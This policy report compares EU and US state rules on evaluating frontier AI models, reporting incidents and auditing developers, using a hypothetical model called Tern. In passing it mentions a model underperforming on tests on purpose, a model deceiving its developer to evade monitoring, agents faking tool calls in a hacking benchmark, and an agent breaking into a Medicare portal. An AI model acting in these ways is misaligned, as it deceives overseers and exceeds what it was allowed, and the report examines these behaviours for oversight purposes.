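METR and Apollo work at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, but laws passed since 2024 give a few outsiders firmer rights. These laws also require developers to assess their most powerful models and report serious incidents.

Most of these laws address disasters. In California, New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon, committed a serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. If Tern gave 100 customers a dangerous dose in one month, that would meet none of these conditions, so the state laws would not require the company's test with 2,000 hard prompts.

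### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems used in sensitive areas. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

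The Act's preamble says the evaluation should take place particularly before a model first goes on the market, but Article 55 itself does not specify when. The preamble also allows the testing to be internal or external, so the Act does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator.

Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 92, it may do so to check compliance when a developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and, unlike evaluators who rely on voluntary agreements, can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

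The rules for high-risk systems deal more directly with monitoring. Suppose Tern's owner sells hospitals a version that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Article 9 requires the company to test it before sale, using measures and thresholds defined in advance. Article 72 then requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and Article 9 requires it to use these data to look for further risks. If nurses' reports show that Tern underestimates chest pain in women, the company must take that finding into account when it assesses risks.

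If a patient dies, the company generally has 10 days after learning of the incident to report it. For most other serious incidents, it has 15 days. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, because an engineer rushing to install a new version might destroy evidence.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed these high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most developers of stand-alone systems are allowed to assess their own compliance.

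### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how developers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. The code's safety chapter focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Signatories to the Code agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The Code defines these outsiders as people who do not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and who reach their conclusions free of its control. A developer does not need outsiders if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working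 days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that offered little access or a very short schedule might find no willing evaluators and then rely on the second exception.

The first exception lets a developer reuse one model's results for another. The developer must already have found the reference model's risks acceptable and must understand them well. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, and the developer must know of no difference in its design or safeguards that could increase the risk. Suppose Tern 3 is a smaller, cheaper version of Tern 2 with the same classifier. If it scores lower on every biology test, the company could rely on Tern 2's assessment. But a low score is weak evidence of low risk if Tern 3 did badly on purpose or if the tests don't cover the dangerous skill.

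Signatories to the Code also monitor a model after release, for example through users' reports and rewards for finding flaws, to check whether its risks are still acceptable. If the findings seriously undermine their earlier reasoning, they have to update the risk assessment they gave the Commission. For their most capable models, they generally update it at least every six months.

As part of this monitoring, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to released models. They agree not to train on these evaluators' prompts or the models' replies without permission. This keeps secret test items out of training data, although evaluators have to trust signatories to comply.

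### Three state laws with one template

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are very similar. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Davis Polk (2026), New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) phases in its duties between January 2027 and January 2028.

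As Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* explains, California requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state and report critical safety incidents. Developers must follow their framework, which has to explain how they decide whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards they use and how they involve outsiders.

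These laws therefore require developers to run whatever tests they have promised. If Tern's owner promises to give the final version of every model 500 biology questions written by experts, it breaks the law by testing a draft instead. If it promises only "appropriate tests", it would be hard to show that it broke its promise. Developers have a reason to keep their promises vague, because under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

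New York and Illinois let the developer publish its report on a new model on release, so customers may have no chance to read it beforehand. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must publish another report for a "substantially modified" version, but it explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. If Tern's owner replaced the blocking classifier and considered this a minor change, customers would have only the report on the old version.

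None of the three laws requires a developer to measure how often its model fails in ordinary use. A developer's framework must cover how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, which requires some monitoring, but a company could meet that duty without reviewing a random sample of conversations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are useful because a model can cause harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

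The rule most likely to cover misuse of a test result is the general ban in New York and Illinois on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer finds no failures in 500 prompts about making a weapon and announces that no user could get help making one. Even if the prompts were a random sample of such requests, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent under the rule of three. The announcement could break the law, but the developer has a defence if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

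### Does misbehaviour in a test count as an incident?

Whether a developer has to report a model's behaviour can depend on whether it occurred in a test. In New York and Illinois, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit" this behaviour. Without this exception, developers would have to report successful red-teaming and might do less of it.

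Some tests reveal behaviour they were not designed to elicit. ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, was meant to measure hacking, but some agents also faked their tool calls. If agents did the same in a similar test in 2027, the developer could not easily claim to have designed the test to elicit deception. A regulator would still have to decide whether the faked calls showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

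New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start no later than when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI took 54 days to notice its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, and a 72-hour reporting limit would not have made it notice sooner. A developer that never searches its old records may never have to report what is in them. The Medicare case might not qualify as a critical incident anyway, because the kinds that could cover it require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm.

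### Who may audit a developer?

SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read confidential material on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

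The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law, not whether the model is safe. If Tern's owner promised to test the final version but tested a draft, the auditor can discover this from the version number. The law does not require the auditor to write new prompts or repeat the test. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a good audit, although the auditor also has to assess its internal controls.

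The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly also lets state officials request the report, but the developer may redact the officials' copy for reasons such as trade secrets. This is a weakness because redactions could hide important evidence from the state, as they did from readers of METR's study of Anthropic.

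California has more detailed rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered" audit, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of a model's abilities would probably not be a covered audit, so an evaluator could run one without registering.

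The text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules on conflicts of interest:

- Auditors may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit is allowed.
- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any system or assessment they designed or ran for the company.
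- The auditing firm may not assign people who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- People conducting the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in it.

Some of the arrangements in the previous section could conflict with these rules. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is a business relationship even if neither company owns shares in the other. Illinois forbids only a "financial interest", which its law does not define, so California's wording covers such cases more clearly. Irregular, which built cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, could not conduct a covered audit of those tests.

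An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, they can join the company as soon as the audit ends. Accountants licensed in California can follow their own professional rules on independence instead.

Under AB 1405, an auditor's report must disclose any material gaps in evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If Tern's owner refused to show the auditor its monitoring records, readers of the report would at least learn that something was missing. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company.

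SB 813, a companion law, requires the state to develop criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in AI risks. They may charge market rates but must reach their conclusions free of control by the company they audit. Developers do not have to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

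At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors. It feared that a registry would make poor audits look credible. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with audits of company accounts and called the bill "a good first step".

The Chamber is right about the lack of standards, and the timetable makes the problem worse. Illinois will start requiring audits in the same month that California's criteria for expert auditors are due, a year before the registry has to open. Still, auditors may never develop standards if nobody hires them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects California's laws to help prepare for compulsory audits (MLex, 2026). A separate New York State Senate bill would add outside verification of developers'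 frameworks to the RAISE Act.

### Federal and voluntary arrangements

No US federal law yet imposes comparable duties. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, proposes federal oversight of frontier AI. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026).

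The government did not publish the framework for these reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release it. Even if the test items have to stay secret, the government could publish its rules for choosing tests and using their results. Without those rules, outsiders cannot judge what a favourable review means.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor might be embarrassed but would not be fined for breaking it.

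NIST's documents on benchmarks and monitoring are also voluntary, and neither determines whether a developer may release a model. Its draft guidance on automated benchmarks recommends ways to design, run and report these tests. Its publication on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, mainly describes unsolved problems.

### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Status | Before release | After release | Independence |
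|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluation, including adversarial tests | Report serious incidents | Outside testing optional, but the Commission can appoint experts |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests with measures fixed in advance | Monitor performance and use the data to look for new risks | Outside assessment for some systems |
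| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Full risk assessment | Monitor and update the assessment | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Follow own framework and publish a report | Report incidents within 15 days | Describe use of outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Same as California | Report incidents within 72 hours | Describe use of outsiders |
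| Illinois SB 315 | Phased in from January 2027 to January 2028 | Same as California | Report incidents within 72 hours | Annual outside audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria due January 2028, registry January 2029 | No duty to test | No duty to monitor | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal controls | Internal controls | Outside auditor |
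| NIST documents | Voluntary | Advice on automated benchmarks | Account of monitoring problems | No duty |

### Should the law say when data qualify for reuse?

None of these laws has a process like the US military's for deciding which earlier data can count in a later evaluation. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest. They define testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of a system before sale, but do not specify how the data must be independent. Developers also have to consider where their data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them. Tern's owner would therefore have to record that its test items came from patients' conversations, but no rule limits how many times it may use them.

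Article 59 of the AI Act makes an exception to the usual limits on using personal data for a new purpose. In a regulatory sandbox, where developers try out systems under official supervision, they may use personal data collected for another purpose to build and test certain systems that serve the public interest. They may do so only if anonymous data would not be enough, and they must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them afterwards. These conditions protect patients' privacy, but the resulting test could still be biased.

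To reduce paperwork, SB 813 requires California to accept, as far as practicable, reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also meet the state's own. For example, an audit written for Illinois might also serve in California. California could accept a report on a model that the company has since replaced, unless its criteria also require reports to state which version the auditor examined.

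The main argument for a rule is that readers of developers' reports cannot see how the developers got their results. Suppose Tern's engineers tuned the new version on old test items and then tested it on the same items. The company could still publish an excellent score, accurately describe its test as part of its risk assessment, and follow its framework fully. An auditor in Illinois might notice the overlap but would have no rule to cite against it. If the law required developers to disclose such overlaps, the auditor could check the disclosure against the company's records.

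Opponents could object that a detailed rule would soon be out of date. OpenAI published its study of replayed conversations only in 2026, and a law written a year earlier might not have allowed for that method. A strict approval process could also delay urgent uses of monitoring data, such as a search after a report of serious harm. Cost is a weaker objection, because these state laws place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

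The military rules avoid the first problem by letting testers choose their own criteria, but those testers do not answer to the contractor. If Tern's owner could write its own criteria and nobody checked them, the rule would achieve little. A narrow duty to disclose reused data is therefore easier to justify than detailed statistical standards in a statute. California could add this duty to the criteria it is writing under SB 813. It has to review those criteria regularly, so it would not need a new law each time methods changed.
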